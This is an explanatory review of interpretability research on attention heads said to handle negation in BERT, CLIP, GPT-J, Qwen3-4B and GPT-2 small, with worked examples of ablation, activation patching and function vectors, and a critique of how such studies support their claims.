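# Attention heads for negation and for topic shifts in language models

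## Attention heads and the ways of testing what they do

An attention head is one of the small, repeated units inside a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's large language models. A transformer handles text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). Most of its parts work on one token at a time, but attention heads carry information between tokens. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still use because it is small enough to test exhaustively, has 12 layers of 12 heads each, 144 in all. Large models have hundreds or thousands of heads. Researchers label heads by layer and number, so L5H11 means head 11 in layer 5, though some papers count from 0 and others from 1.

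Some researchers report heads that specialise in negation, such as the "not" in "can not". Others look for heads that reflect a discussion's coherence or topic. The evidence on negation is direct, and much of it dates from 2026. The evidence on topic shifts is mostly indirect and comes from work on related questions. In both cases, what "specialise" means depends heavily on the experiment used to support the claim.

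### What a head computes

Every token has a vector called the residual stream. It starts as a list of numbers representing the token, and each layer adds its output to this vector. At the end, the model multiplies the last token's vector by an output matrix, which gives a score, called a logit, for every word in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities for the next word.

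A head takes information from the residual streams of the current token and the tokens before it, and adds a result to the stream of the current one. From the current token's vector it computes a query, and from each available token a key. Both are short lists of numbers, often 64 or 128 long. Multiplying query and key entry by entry and summing gives a match score, and softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. The head also computes a value for each token, sums the values in proportion to the weights, and passes the sum through an output matrix. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write this in a form close to the following:

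$$a_{i,j} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\left(\frac{(x_i W_Q)\cdot(x_j W_K)}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right), \qquad \mathrm{head}(x)_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{i,j}\, x_j W_V W_O$$

Here $x_i$ is the residual stream at the current token, $x_j$ the stream at a token it can read from, $a_{i,j}$ the attention weight between them, and $d_h$ the length of the query. The head's four $W$ matrices are learned in training. $W_Q$ and $W_K$ form the QK circuit, which determines which tokens the head attends to. $W_V$ and $W_O$ form the OV circuit, which determines what it writes to the residual stream from those tokens. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, stressed that the two circuits are separable, and that the heads in a layer work independently and their outputs add up.

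Take a head working at the last word of "The bird can not", with invented numbers and queries only four entries long. Let the query at "not" be (2, 0, 2, 0). Dividing by $\sqrt{4} = 2$ gives:

| Token | Key | Query · key | Score | e to the score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| bird | (2, 0, 1, 0) | 6 | 3 | 20.09 | 0.81 |
| can | (1, 0, 0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.11 |
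| not | (0, 0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

The head takes 81% of its input from "bird". Suppose its OV circuit turns "bird" into a vector that lowers the logit of "fly" by 1 and raises the logit of "read" by 0.5, and produces almost nothing from the other three tokens. The head's output then lowers "fly" by 0.81 and raises "read" by about 0.41. That would make it a decent candidate for a negation head, because it attends from "not" to the noun and lowers the logit of what that noun usually does. But a plot of its attention would show only a thick line from "not" to "bird", which would look the same if the OV circuit raised the logit of "fly".

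### Negation and changes of topic

The negation cue is the word that negates, such as "cannot" in "The bird cannot fly". The negation scope is the stretch of words whose meaning the cue reverses. In "She did not lock the door, but she closed the window", the scope of "not" is "lock the door", and the clause about the window is outside it. A head can respond to the cue without tracking the scope, and a test that uses only sentences as short as "The bird can not" cannot show whether it does both.

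A topic shift is a point where the subject changes, as at "anyway" in "The train was late again; anyway, what should we cook tonight?" With chatbots, the term covers two different events. In the first, a user who has been asking about a tax return asks for a pasta recipe, and the model follows. This shift is in the user's words, where a head could detect it. In the second, the user keeps asking about the tax return, but the model's answer drifts to pasta. Nothing in the prompt marks this shift; the model generates it token by token. A head that matters for following the user may not matter for drifting, so evidence about one is at most weak evidence about the other.

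### Attention patterns, and why they stopped counting as proof

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort the evidence on a scale borrowed from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Observation can show that two things go together, but the stronger claim that changing one changes the other requires intervention. Reading attention patterns, probing, reading weights and using the logit lens are forms of observation, while ablation and activation patching are interventions.

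Reading attention patterns is the easiest of these methods. A researcher plots the weights as lines between words and looks for lines that make sense, such as one from "not" to a verb. For some years, many papers treated such lines as explanations of what the model did. Jain and Wallace (2019) tested this in *Attention is not Explanation*. On one negative film review, their classifier's attention highlighted "waste". They constructed different weights that highlighted "was", and the prediction stayed at 0.01, firmly negative. Attention also agreed only loosely with other measures of which words mattered. Its average rank correlation with a gradient-based measure was about 0.37 on film reviews and around 0.1 on newsgroup posts.

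Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, deleted the most-attended item and rescaled the remaining weights. They compared this with deleting a random item. On four datasets, neither deletion changed the label for 84 to 90% of the texts. When only one of the two changed the label, it was usually deleting the top item that did so, so the weights carried some information. They called attention a noisy predictor of importance.

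Within months, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that Jain and Wallace had put the substitute weights into a finished model, one text at a time, so no trained model had ever produced them. They fed attention weights into a simpler classifier that saw each word without its context. On a set of hospital records, the original weights gave an F1 score (a measure of accuracy) of 0.753, compared with 0.404 for uniform weights and 0.503 for weights from a model trained to attend to different words. On a second medical dataset, the weights from the model trained this way did just as well as the originals. They concluded that attention can be an explanation without being the only one. That seems right, but anyone who uses an attention map to explain a model's output still has to show that the explanation holds.

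These experiments mainly used recurrent networks, an older design with far fewer attention weights to inspect. For transformers, there is a more mechanical reason for doubt. A token contributes its weight times its transformed vector, but an attention plot shows only the weight. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured the product in BERT, Google's 2018 text encoder. BERT's heads put heavy weight on the separator token that marks the end of a passage, but the vectors there are short. Weight and vector length had a correlation of −0.69 on that token, so the two largely cancelled out.

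Newer models do something similar on a larger scale. A survey, *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), reports that in Llama and other common models the first token often gets the largest weight in 98% of heads. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) found that almost 80% of all attention goes to that token for a typical prompt in the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama. The paper also describes a first-layer head in Google's Gemma 7B that usually attends to the first token, whose value vector is small, so the head adds almost nothing. When the previous token is an apostrophe, the head responds strongly. A head for "not" could behave in the same way, and it would then look inactive when averaged over ordinary text.

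An attention head may be unnecessary to the model even if its attention is sharply focused. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026), a study of a transformer for tables rather than language, compares two first-layer heads with equally concentrated attention, and finds that removing one did a lot of damage while removing the other did almost none.

### Probes, weights and the logit lens

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to recover some property of the text from a model's internal vectors. If a probe can tell from the output of L5H11 whether the sentence contains a negation, that output contains the information. Joshi and colleagues conclude only that the property is decodable, because the result doesn't yet show that this part of the model computes it or that later parts use it. The test is especially easy to pass for negation, since a head only has to copy forward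 the word "not" from the input.

A head's weights can be read without running any text. In attention-only models with one or two layers, Elhage and colleagues multiplied a head's OV circuit by the model's input and output matrices, which gives a table with a row and a column for every word in the vocabulary. Each entry is the amount by which attending to one word raises or lowers the logit of another. A matching table for the QK circuit shows which words the head attends to from each word. A negation head like the one invented above would show up as a negative entry from "bird" to "fly". In a full-sized model, later heads read vectors that earlier layers have changed, so a table of raw words only partly describes their input. The table also cannot show whether the head is active on a given sentence.

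The logit lens applies the model's output matrix to an internal vector before the model has finished, which turns the vector into a list of words it makes more or less likely. Applied to a single head, it gives the numbers in the example, where "fly" goes down 0.81 and "read" goes up 0.41. Ferrando and colleagues call this direct logit attribution. It measures only the head's direct effect on the output, so a head that works by feeding a later head may show nothing readable. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens failed to give plausible predictions on the models BLOOM and GPT Neo, and proposes a corrected version.

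### Ablation, worked through

Ablation means switching a head off and measuring how the model's output changes. The usual measure is the logit difference, which is the logit of the right word minus the logit of a chosen wrong one. Suppose that after "The bird can not" the intact model gives "read" a logit of 11.0 and "fly" 9.5. The difference is 1.5, and since logits are on a logarithmic scale, "read" is $e^{1.5}$, or about 4.5, times as likely as "fly". Removing the invented head takes away the 0.41 it added to "read", which falls to about 10.6, and the 0.81 it subtracted from "fly", which rises to about 10.3. The head therefore accounted for 1.2 of the original difference, and with the remaining 0.3, "read" is only 1.35 times as likely as "fly".

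*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) tested GPT-2 small on sentences in which John and Mary go to a shop and John hands a bottle of milk to someone. The model gave the right name a higher logit than the other name 99.3% of the time, and the average logit difference was 3.56. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) reports a difference of 3.55 on the same task, which it converts into odds of about 35 to 1.

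Counting right answers would have missed the effect in the bird example, since "read" stays ahead of "fly" after the ablation. Huang (2026) makes this point in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* with GPT-2 small, which got 99.5% on a word-copying task and 0% on simple arithmetic. When accuracy is near 100%, an ablation can reduce the model's confidence in the right answer without changing the score, and when accuracy is already 0%, the score can't drop any further.

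Huang also found a coding error that is easy to make. The heads' outputs sit side by side until the output matrix mixes them, so code that blanks out "head 7" after the mixing removes part of every head's output. On the copying task, the faulty and correct methods gave almost unrelated results (a correlation of 0.057), and their lists of the five most important heads had no head in common.

A correct ablation can mislead too. Setting a head's output to zero puts the model in a state that never occurred in training, so some of the damage may come from giving later layers unfamiliar input. Researchers often substitute the head's average output, which helps somewhat. Other heads may also compensate for the missing one. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, cite a measurement in which such compensation restored about 0.7 of the lost effect. At that rate,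 the bird head's effect of 1.2 would be measured as less than 0.4.

When several heads contribute to the same behavior, switching them off one at a time can understate their combined effect. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), switching off four first-layer heads together cut accuracy on a test task from 0.843 to 0.151, while switching off any one of them left accuracy between 0.596 and 0.831. As a control, switching off four other heads in the same layer together left accuracy nearly unchanged at 0.847.

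### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces a component's output with its output from a different prompt. In an example from *PatchLens* (2026), a researcher runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and stores its internal vectors, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in", replacing one vector with its stored counterpart. If the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", the stored vector carried the information that distinguishes the two prompts.

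Heimersheim and Nanda explain why patching is more precise than ablation. A prompt about the Colosseum is also an English sentence and a statement about a place, and ablating a head disturbs whatever the head contributes to processing any of these. Patching between two prompts leaves alone everything they share. For negation, a suitable pair would be "The bird can not" and "The bird can also", which have the same length, so every position has a counterpart.

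The swap can run in either direction. Putting the head's output from the "also" sentence into the "not" sentence tests whether the original output was necessary for the model to prefer "read". Putting the "not" output into the "also" sentence tests whether that output is sufficient to produce the negative answer. A study that reports only one direction can overlook heads that matter. If either of two heads could do the job alone, the necessity test will miss both, because the unchanged head still does it. The sufficiency test will miss two heads that the model needs at the same time, since restoring only one has no effect.

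Patching tests only the effect of the difference between the chosen prompts. The pair above would also identify a head that responds to the word "also" but not to negation, so careful studies use several contrasts. Joshi and colleagues insist that a changed answer shows an effect on the prompts tested, not that the researcher has found the only mechanism or that it will behave the same way on other text.

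### Three questions for a claimed specialist

Calling a head a "negation head" implies that the head processes negation, that the model needs the head for this, and that the head does little else. Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

To show that a head handles negation, researchers have to examine both its QK and OV circuits. The head should attend to negation cues more than to similar words, and its output should shift the prediction in the negated direction. Inspecting the weights and applying the logit lens help to test this, and a sufficiency patch helps more. To test whether the head is necessary, researchers should use ablation or a necessity patch and compare the effect with that of randomly chosen heads, on sentences that were not used to select the head.

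The hardest claim to establish, and the one most often left untested, is that a negation head does little else. Testing it requires text that has nothing to do with negation. Huang ran a similar test on the five heads that mattered most for copying words in GPT-2 small. Removing one of them lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.029 for random heads. But the evidence that these heads mattered more for copying than for arithmetic was weak, since random sets of five heads showed as large a gap between the two tasks 7.8% of the time, and 27.4% of the time in a larger repeat. The five heads selected in DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of the model, passed the same test comfortably, so the result can differ between closely related models. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) lists heads with several unrelated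 functions among the method's main limitations.

The four heads in *Spectral Probe-Circuits* seem more specific to their task. Removing them ruined the model's performance on the test task but raised its error on ordinary text only from 1.706 to 1.823, about as much as removing four control heads did (1.802). Still, removing them did make the model somewhat worse on ordinary text, and an average over all text could hide a second function that the heads rarely perform.

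## BERT and CLIP: negation heads in text encoders

A text encoder such as BERT turns a passage into vectors for other software to use, whereas GPT-2 continues the text. BERT's heads can also attend in both directions, which matters for negation. In "and you know not whether for good or ill", from a Sherlock Holmes story, the scope of "not" includes "you" and "know". In BERT, both words can attend forward to "not", which is impossible in GPT-2.

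In *How does BERT's attention change when you fine-tune?*, Zhao and Bethard (2020) looked for heads in which words inside the scope of a negation attend mainly to the negation cue, and words outside it attend mainly to something else.

### A head as a classifier

This idea turns every head into a classifier that needs no training of its own. A word counts as negated if the head's largest attention weight from that word goes to the cue:

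$$\mathrm{negated}(i) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \arg\max_j\, a_{i,j} = c \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

As before, $a_{i,j}$ is the attention weight. The researchers supply $c$, the position of the cue. They compared the labels with scopes that human annotators had marked in Sherlock Holmes stories. Precision ($P$) is the percentage of words labelled as negated that the annotators also marked as negated. Recall ($R$) is the percentage of the annotators' negated words that the head also labels as negated. F1 combines the two as $2PR/(P+R)$, so it is high only when both are high.

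BERT-base, the smaller version of the model, has 144 heads. The best was L8H4, counting layers and heads from 1.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L8H4 | 76.2 | 41.5 | 53.8 |
| Average head | 49.5 | 5.2 | 9.0 |
| Best fixed offset (always attend to the previous word) | 83.5 | 11.6 | 20.4 |
| Label every word as negated | 34.0 | 100.0 | 50.7 |

L8H4 scores far above the average head and any rule based on a fixed distance. But it beats the crudest baseline, which labels every word as negated, by only 3.1 points. It was also chosen as the best of 144 candidates on the same sentences used to score it, which tends to inflate the top score.

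The two methods make very different errors, though, which F1 doesn't show. In a text of 1,000 words with 340 inside a negation scope, the baseline labels all 1,000 as in scope and gets 660 wrong. L8H4 labels about 185 as in scope, gets 141 right and misses the other 199 negated words. So a word that attends mainly to the cue in this head is usually in the scope, but most words in the scope attend mainly to something else. The average head's very low recall is less surprising, because *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019) had already reported that much of BERT's attention goes to the separator token.

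In three other models, the best head scored below the 50.7 baseline, with 41.0 in BERT-large and 31.1 and 32.3 in the base and large versions of RoBERTa, a retrained relative of BERT. Zhao and Bethard write that all four models have heads that track negation better than the simple baselines, but the best heads in these three beat only the fixed-offset baselines.

### Distance, a second corpus and fine-tuning

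A head could get good precision without tracking scope, for instance if nearby words attended to the cue regardless of grammar. To check this, Zhao and Bethard used a regression that predicts how strongly each word attends to the cue in L8H4 from the word's distance from the cue and whether it is in the scope. The coefficients were 0.310 for scope and 0.043 for distance. These are on different scales, so the variance each factor explains is a better comparison. It was 207.7 for scope and 1.5 for distance.

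That makes nearness an unlikely explanation. Grammar is still a possible one, because the scope of a negation often coincides with a clause. A head that links the words of a clause to any adverb beside its verb would attend to "not" in the same pattern, and would attend to "also" just as much. The test cannot detect this because it is defined only for sentences that contain a negation cue.

They also tested all the heads on a second corpus, of film, book and product reviews, whose annotators had followed different rules. L8H4 ranked first again, which is good evidence that its first result was not just due to picking the best of 144 heads. Across all heads, the rank correlation between the two corpora for F1 was 0.415 (Kendall's tau), meaning that about 71% of pairs of heads ranked in the same order in both. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because part of the agreement may come from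 attention patterns unrelated to negation. For example, a head that always attends to the previous word would also score much the same in both corpora.

Zhao and Bethard put more weight on fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on a particular task. They reasoned that if BERT represents scope through attention to the cue, training it to detect scope should strengthen that attention. They fine-tuned each model on 662 examples of negation, with braces around the cue, to label every word as inside or outside the scope. As a control, they fine-tuned fresh copies on a task in which each distinct word had a fixed, arbitrary label. A model can solve this task only by memorising each word's label, so knowledge of negation doesn't help. They repeated each training ten times. The table gives F1 scores for attention to the cue.

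| Model | Best head before | Average head before | Average head after control task | Average head after scope task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 53.8 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 11.1 |
| RoBERTa-base | 31.1 | 12.1 | 12.0 | 13.4 |
| BERT-large | 41.0 | 5.9 | 8.3 | 8.0 |
| RoBERTa-large | 32.3 | 9.4 | 11.5 | 13.2 |

Scope training raised the average in all four models, but only the two base models gained significantly more than their controls. In BERT-large, memorising arbitrary labels raised the average slightly more than learning about negation did. Without the control task, the results for all four models would have appeared to support the hypothesis.

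In BERT-base, L8H4's score rose from 53.8 to 67.7 after scope training and was 53.1 after the control. The full fine-tuned model reached an F1 of 92.8 on the scope task, so it must get much of its information about scope from sources other than this head's strongest attention weight.

The heads with the highest starting scores did not generally improve most. In BERT-base the correlation between a head's starting score and its gain was close to zero (0.085), and in the other three models it was slightly negative. L8H4 is something of an exception, gaining 13.9 points when the average head gained 2.1. The largest gains were spread over many heads in layers 6 to 10. Zhao and Bethard suggest that this spread could explain why transformers often still perform well after losing a few heads.

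They did not switch any heads off to find out. They also left the value vectors for later work, so their results show what L8H4 attends to but not what it outputs. By the standards of the previous section, L8H4 has passed about half of the first test for a negation head, and nobody has run the other two tests on it.

### CLIP: how "no" reaches the end of the sentence

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, scores how well a caption fits a picture. It has one encoder for images and one for text. The text encoder has 12 layers of 8 heads, and each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, as in GPT-2. CLIP compares the picture with a single vector, taken from a marker at the end of the caption. The word "no" can therefore affect the score only if attention heads move information about it to that marker.

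Quantmeyer, Mosteiro and Gatt (2024), in *How and where does CLIP process negation?*, traced negation through CLIP's text encoder. They used 490 images, each with a right and a wrong caption, such as "There are some giraffes" and "There are no giraffes". The word "some" keeps the two captions the same length. CLIP gave the right caption the higher score 68.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

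Their method, causal tracing, is activation patching applied to one layer and position of the text encoder at a time. They patched from the "no" caption into the "some" caption and measured how far the score moved towards that of the "no" caption. When "some" is right and "no" is wrong, the effect at layer $\ell$ and position $p$ is

$$\mathrm{CTE}(\ell, p) = \frac{S_{\text{some}} - S^{*}_{\ell,p}}{S_{\text{some}} - S_{\text{no}}}$$

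where $S$ is the caption's similarity to the image and $S^{*}$ the similarity after the swap. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the "some" caption scores 25 and the "no" caption 22. If one swap lowers 25 to 23, that vector carries two thirds of the difference. In the terms of the previous section this is a sufficiency test.

The analysis focused on captions that CLIP got right by a clear margin. In 81 of these cases the wrong caption contained "no", and the effect at that word fell gradually from 1.00 at the input to 0.69 at layer 3, then dropped to 0.18 at layer 4. At the same layer the effect rose from 0.07 to 0.36 at the full stop and from 0.01 to 0.19 at the end marker. The effect at the end marker then grew until it reached 1.00 at the last layer. CLIP seems to store part of the information about "no" at the full stop before moving it to the end marker. In the 72 cases where the right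 caption contained "no", much of the information also went to the noun, whose first token had an effect of 0.60 at layer 4.

The value at the input must be 1.00 because the captions differ only in that word. High values in the next few layers therefore show mainly that the information has not moved yet, and are not evidence that those layers work out what "no" means.

To find the heads that might move this information, Quantmeyer and colleagues measured how much more attention each head paid to "no" than to "some" in the same position. This is a better test than the one for BERT, since a head that attends equally to either word scores zero. Only 8% of the heads scored above 0.1, most of them in early layers. L4H2 scored highest, at 0.38 or 0.39 depending on which caption contained "no". Its extra attention came mostly from the full stop, which begins to matter in that same layer.

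The coincidence is striking but does not establish L4H2's role, because the swaps replaced the whole vector at a position, which includes the output of every head up to that layer. Patching L4H2 alone would have tested its role directly, as *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (2026) later did with heads in a different model. The comparison also covers only "no" and "some", and a head that distinguishes them may ignore "not" or "without".

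On 554 sentences from another dataset, again with "no" and "some", L4H2 still stood out with a score of 0.21, though L2H1 overtook it at 0.26. More damagingly, L4H2 attended to "no" about as selectively when CLIP chose the wrong caption as when it chose the right one. No head that scored at least 0.1 had a correlation stronger than 0.2 between its selective attention and CLIP's margin for the right caption. If L4H2 does carry "no" forward, something later in the model determines whether CLIP uses it well.

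Some of CLIP's errors may have little to do with language, since accuracy rose to 85% when Quantmeyer and colleagues kept only pictures in which the object filled at least a tenth of the image. They also doubt that causal tracing suits a skill CLIP performs so unreliably, because the method measures how much of an effect a vector restores, and there is little effect to restore when CLIP fails.

### Later work on CLIP

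Abbasi, Taghipour and Beheshti (2026), in *NAST*, repeated the tracing on captions for chest X-rays, with pairs such as "There is no edema" and "There is severe edema". They again found a strong effect in layers 0 to 3, a sharp drop at layer 4, and then a gradual recovery as the effect shifted to the end marker. This is useful support for the earlier result because the captions and the contrasting word were both new. They interpret this as a sign that the early layers do most of the computation for negation, but the tracing doesn't establish that, for the reason given above.

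They then fine-tuned CLIP with larger updates in the layers that had scored highest. The model picked the right description from five to seven options for 55.6% of X-rays, up from 24.6%. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 38.9%, but that version trained without the sets of competing descriptions, so the choice of layers does not explain the whole gap. Xu (2026), in *Omni-NegCLIP*, also studied whole layers rather than individual heads. Xu fine-tuned the text encoder's 12 layers one at a time and found that the early ones learned to handle negated captions better than the late ones, which is separate evidence that early layers are a good place to intervene.

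CLIP's text encoder apparently retains the negation word, even though CLIP has trouble with negation. Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues (2026), in *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models*, trained a probe on the end marker's vector to tell 4,000 captions from their negated versions. By layer 4, the probe was at least 99% accurate in three versions of CLIP. In the tracing by Quantmeyer and colleagues, the end marker at layer 4 carried only about a fifth of the effect on the score. The datasets differ, but the contrast illustrates how a probe can detect a property almost perfectly at a point where the property has little effect on the score.

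Sammani and colleagues also used the probe to change CLIP's behavior. They mixed the probe's direction into the end marker's vector at every layer, which raised the share of negated searches with a correct top image from 44.9% to 54.3%, as judged by another AI model. CLIP therefore already contained the information in a form that the rest of the model could use if it was made stronger.

Vu and Sheshappanavar (2025), in *Improving Negation Understanding in Medical Vision-Language Models via Contrastive Fine-Tuning*, zeroed each of the 96 heads in the CLIP text encoder of CheXagent, a model for chest X-rays, and recorded the change in similarity between an image and the prompt "No evidence of pleural effusion." In the original model, a few scattered heads mattered. After fine-tuning on opposed pairs of prompts and images, the influential heads clustered in the middle and late layers. But the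 test used only one prompt and one image, with no affirmative prompt for comparison, so it can't distinguish heads that process "No" from heads that process "pleural effusion".

### Cue and scope in GPT-J and Qwen3-4B

Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026), in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, returned to negation cues and scopes with two models that generate text, GPT-J (6 billion parameters, from 2021) and Alibaba's newer Qwen3-4B. They gave each model ten worked examples followed by a new sentence. In the cue task, the model had to output the negating word. In the scope task, it had to copy out the negated words, bracket them, name the last one, or label every token 0 or 1. The sentences came from the review corpus that Zhao and Bethard used as their second test.

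To find the heads that carry these tasks, they used a method from Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*. Given "old: young, hot: cold, big:", a model will probably answer "small". If the answers in the examples are shuffled, the rule disappears and "small" becomes less likely. Todd and colleagues ran the shuffled prompt and replaced one head's output with its average output over properly matched prompts. The resulting rise in the probability of the right answer is the head's causal indirect effect:

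$$\mathrm{CIE}(h) = P(y \mid \tilde{p},\ a_h := \bar{a}_h) - P(y \mid \tilde{p}), \qquad v = \sum_{h \in \text{top ten}} \bar{a}_h$$

Here $\tilde{p}$ is the shuffled prompt, $y$ is the right answer and $\bar{a}_h$ is the head's average output on matched prompts for that task. They averaged the effect over many prompts and tasks and kept the ten strongest of GPT-J's 448 heads. The function vector $v$ for a task is the sum of those heads' average outputs for that task.

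Adding $v$ to the residual stream can make the model perform the task with no examples. Across six tasks, including opposites, capital cities and past tenses, GPT-J's accuracy without examples rose from 5.5% to 57.5%. The vector for opposites also worked inside ordinary sentences. After 'When I think of the word "x", it usually means', GPT-J gave the opposite of the word 0.3% of the time without the vector and 67.7% with it.

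Yanaka and Yamamoto ranked heads in a similar way and also kept the top ten, but they measured each head's effect in prompts without examples. The strong heads were in the middle to late layers of both models. Todd and colleagues had found theirs in somewhat earlier layers of GPT-J, one of the two models. Yanaka and Yamamoto's ranking averages each head's effect across tasks, so it does not identify heads specific to negation.

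With no examples in the prompt, the cue vector brought GPT-J to about 90% accuracy and Qwen3-4B to about 80%. These figures cover only sentences that each model had already answered correctly with ten examples, so they measure how much of an existing ability the vector carries.

It is less clear what that ability is. With ten examples, GPT-J found the cue in 62.0% of sentences and Qwen3-4B in 64.3%, while a program that always answers "not" would score 64.7%. A model that had learned only to answer "not" would be right only on sentences where "not" is the cue. The filter would keep only those sentences, so a vector that only promoted the word "not" would score 100%. Todd and colleagues found that function vectors often encode the likely answer words, although those words alone were not enough to reproduce the vectors' effect. Yanaka and Yamamoto do not break their result down by cue, so the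 90% may reflect recognition of cues, a tendency to answer "not", or some of each.

For scope, the vectors reached between 0 and 50%, even on sentences the model had answered correctly with examples. Yanaka and Yamamoto suggest that answers of several words may be hard to convey with a vector, or that the models have a poor grasp of scope. The first explanation can't fully account for the results, because naming the last negated word takes only one word and the vector had little effect there in GPT-J. The second fits GPT-J better than Qwen3-4B. With ten examples, Qwen3-4B copied out the scope correctly 76.0% of the time and bracketed it correctly 69.8%, against 55.7% for the rule that everything after the cue is negated. So Qwen3-4B has some ability to find the scope, but the summed output of ten heads does not transfer that ability well.

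The task vector method, which replaces the entire residual stream at the last token with one from a prompt with examples, tended to work better for scope. Part of what the model needs for scope may therefore come from outside the ten heads, though the task vector also overwrites the existing vector, while the other method adds to it.

The test sentences combined words in ways the examples had not, so the cue vector does carry over to new sentences. But the sample was narrow, since every sentence had "not", "no" or "n't" as its cue, with the scope after it. Such vectors may not carry over as well to new prompt formats. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) built function vectors for seven relations between words, such as opposites and plurals, in four Llama and Qwen models. Vectors for the same relation were nearly orthogonal (almost unrelated in direction)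 when one came from open questions and the other from multiple-choice questions. In one example, a vector for opposites taken from multiple-choice prompts mostly made Llama 3.1 70B more likely to print an opening bracket.

They also ranked heads by how consistently their output represented a relation across formats. In all four models, the top five heads in this ranking included none of the five with the largest causal effect. The seven relations did not include negation cues or scopes. But Yanaka and Yamamoto selected their ten heads by causal effect and built a separate vector for each output format, so their cue vector may partly encode the layout of the prompts used to build it.

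## GPT-2 Small: heads that respond to negation and a head that suppresses repeats

In *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2*, Al Mofael and colleagues changed the output of heads in GPT-2 small and measured the effect on the model's next-word predictions, whereas the studies of BERT and CLIP picked out heads mainly by where they attend. They built 12,000 pairs of sentences that differ only in negation, using eight templates and seven negating forms, including "not", "never", "doesn't" and "can't".

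### The Negation Effect Score

Each prompt stops just before a target word, such as "jump" in "can jump" and "cannot jump". The Negation Effect Score (NES) compares the word's probability in the two versions:

$$\mathrm{NES} = \log P(t \mid a) - \log P(t \mid n)$$

Here $t$ is the target word, $a$ the affirmative prompt and $n$ the negated one. If "jump" has a probability of 0.10 after "can" and 0.02 after "cannot", the score is log 5, or about 1.61. A score of zero means the negation didn't change the word's probability, and a negative score means it made "jump" more likely.

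Al Mofael and colleagues count every score above zero as a failure, but a positive score is closer to a success. The two sentences in a pair differ only in the negation, so the target word is the same in both. A model that handles "cannot" properly should usually make "jump" less likely, which gives a positive score. Counting positive scores as failures would make sense if the target were a word that fits the negated sentence, such as "Germany" after "Paris is not the capital of".

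| Template | Mean NES | Median NES | Scores above zero (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a country | 2.04 | 1.93 | 100.0 |
| Ability ("can") | 0.96 | 0.33 | 60.28 |
| Likes | 3.76 | 3.75 | 100.0 |
| Job | 1.30 | 0.94 | 83.74 |
| Color | 0.99 | 1.02 | 86.28 |
| Has an object | 0.08 | 0.01 | 50.76 |
| In a container | 1.88 | 0.12 | 54.98 |
| Drives a vehicle | −2.26 | −3.19 | 24.57 |

In sentences about capitals, negation typically makes the country's name about 7.7 times less likely (a mean of 2.04). This is a strong response in the right direction, yet the paper counts GPT-2 as failing on every one of these sentences. The strange result is for vehicles, which the paper treats as the best even though negation typically makes the target almost ten times more likely.

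The score also doesn't show whether the model still prefers the wrong word. If the probability of "France" fell from 0.77 to 0.10 after "Paris is not the capital of", the score would be 2.04, yet "France" might still be the top prediction. That would still be a failure, probably the kind Al Mofael and colleagues meant when they wrote of factual bias overriding the negation.

### L5H11 and its neighbours

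The experiments on heads used the ability sentences, with 268 pairs for each of five negating forms. The heads were chosen on 938 of these 1,340 pairs and tested on the other 402. Testing on separate pairs is a better design than scoring BERT's L8H4 on the sentences used to select it, although both sets of pairs come from one template.

They patched the attention output at the last token from the affirmative prompt into the negated one, first for whole layers and then for single heads. The score changed most in layers 4 and 5, and most of the influential heads were in layers 4 to 6. L5H11 and L4H4 stood out, and patching either one raised the score.

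Next they set the outputs of the top-ranked heads to zero in the negated prompt, adding heads one at a time from the highest-ranked down. The average score rose for all five negating forms. Zeroing random heads barely changed the score, and replacing outputs with stored copies of themselves changed nothing, which rules out a fault in the patching code. The paper plots the effects of the single heads and the random controls but gives no numbers for them, so the size of the difference is hard to judge.

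The control suggests that the selected heads matter more than random ones on these sentences, but it is much less clear that they help with negation. Al Mofael and colleagues interpret the higher score as weaker sensitivity to negation, but they altered only the negated prompt. The probability of "jump" after "can" stayed the same, so the score could rise only if "jump" became less likely after "cannot". In the example above, a rise from 1.61 to 1.80 would mean that the probability of "jump" fell from 0.020 to about 0.017. Going by the formula, these heads had been making "jump" more likely after "cannot", and the model responded more strongly to the negation without them.

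The "rescue" step has a similar problem. After switching the heads off, Al Mofael and colleagues inserted the outputs the same heads had produced in the affirmative prompt, but restoring what they had removed would have required the outputs from the negated prompt. If the heads carried the meaning of "cannot", their outputs from "can" should have made "jump" more likely and lowered the score, but the score went up again. Al Mofael and colleagues take this as proof that the heads are sufficient to bring back an affirmative bias, but by their own formula the affirmative outputs made the target even less likely. They did not run the sufficiency test for negation, which would insert the heads' outputs from the "cannot" prompt into the "can" prompt.

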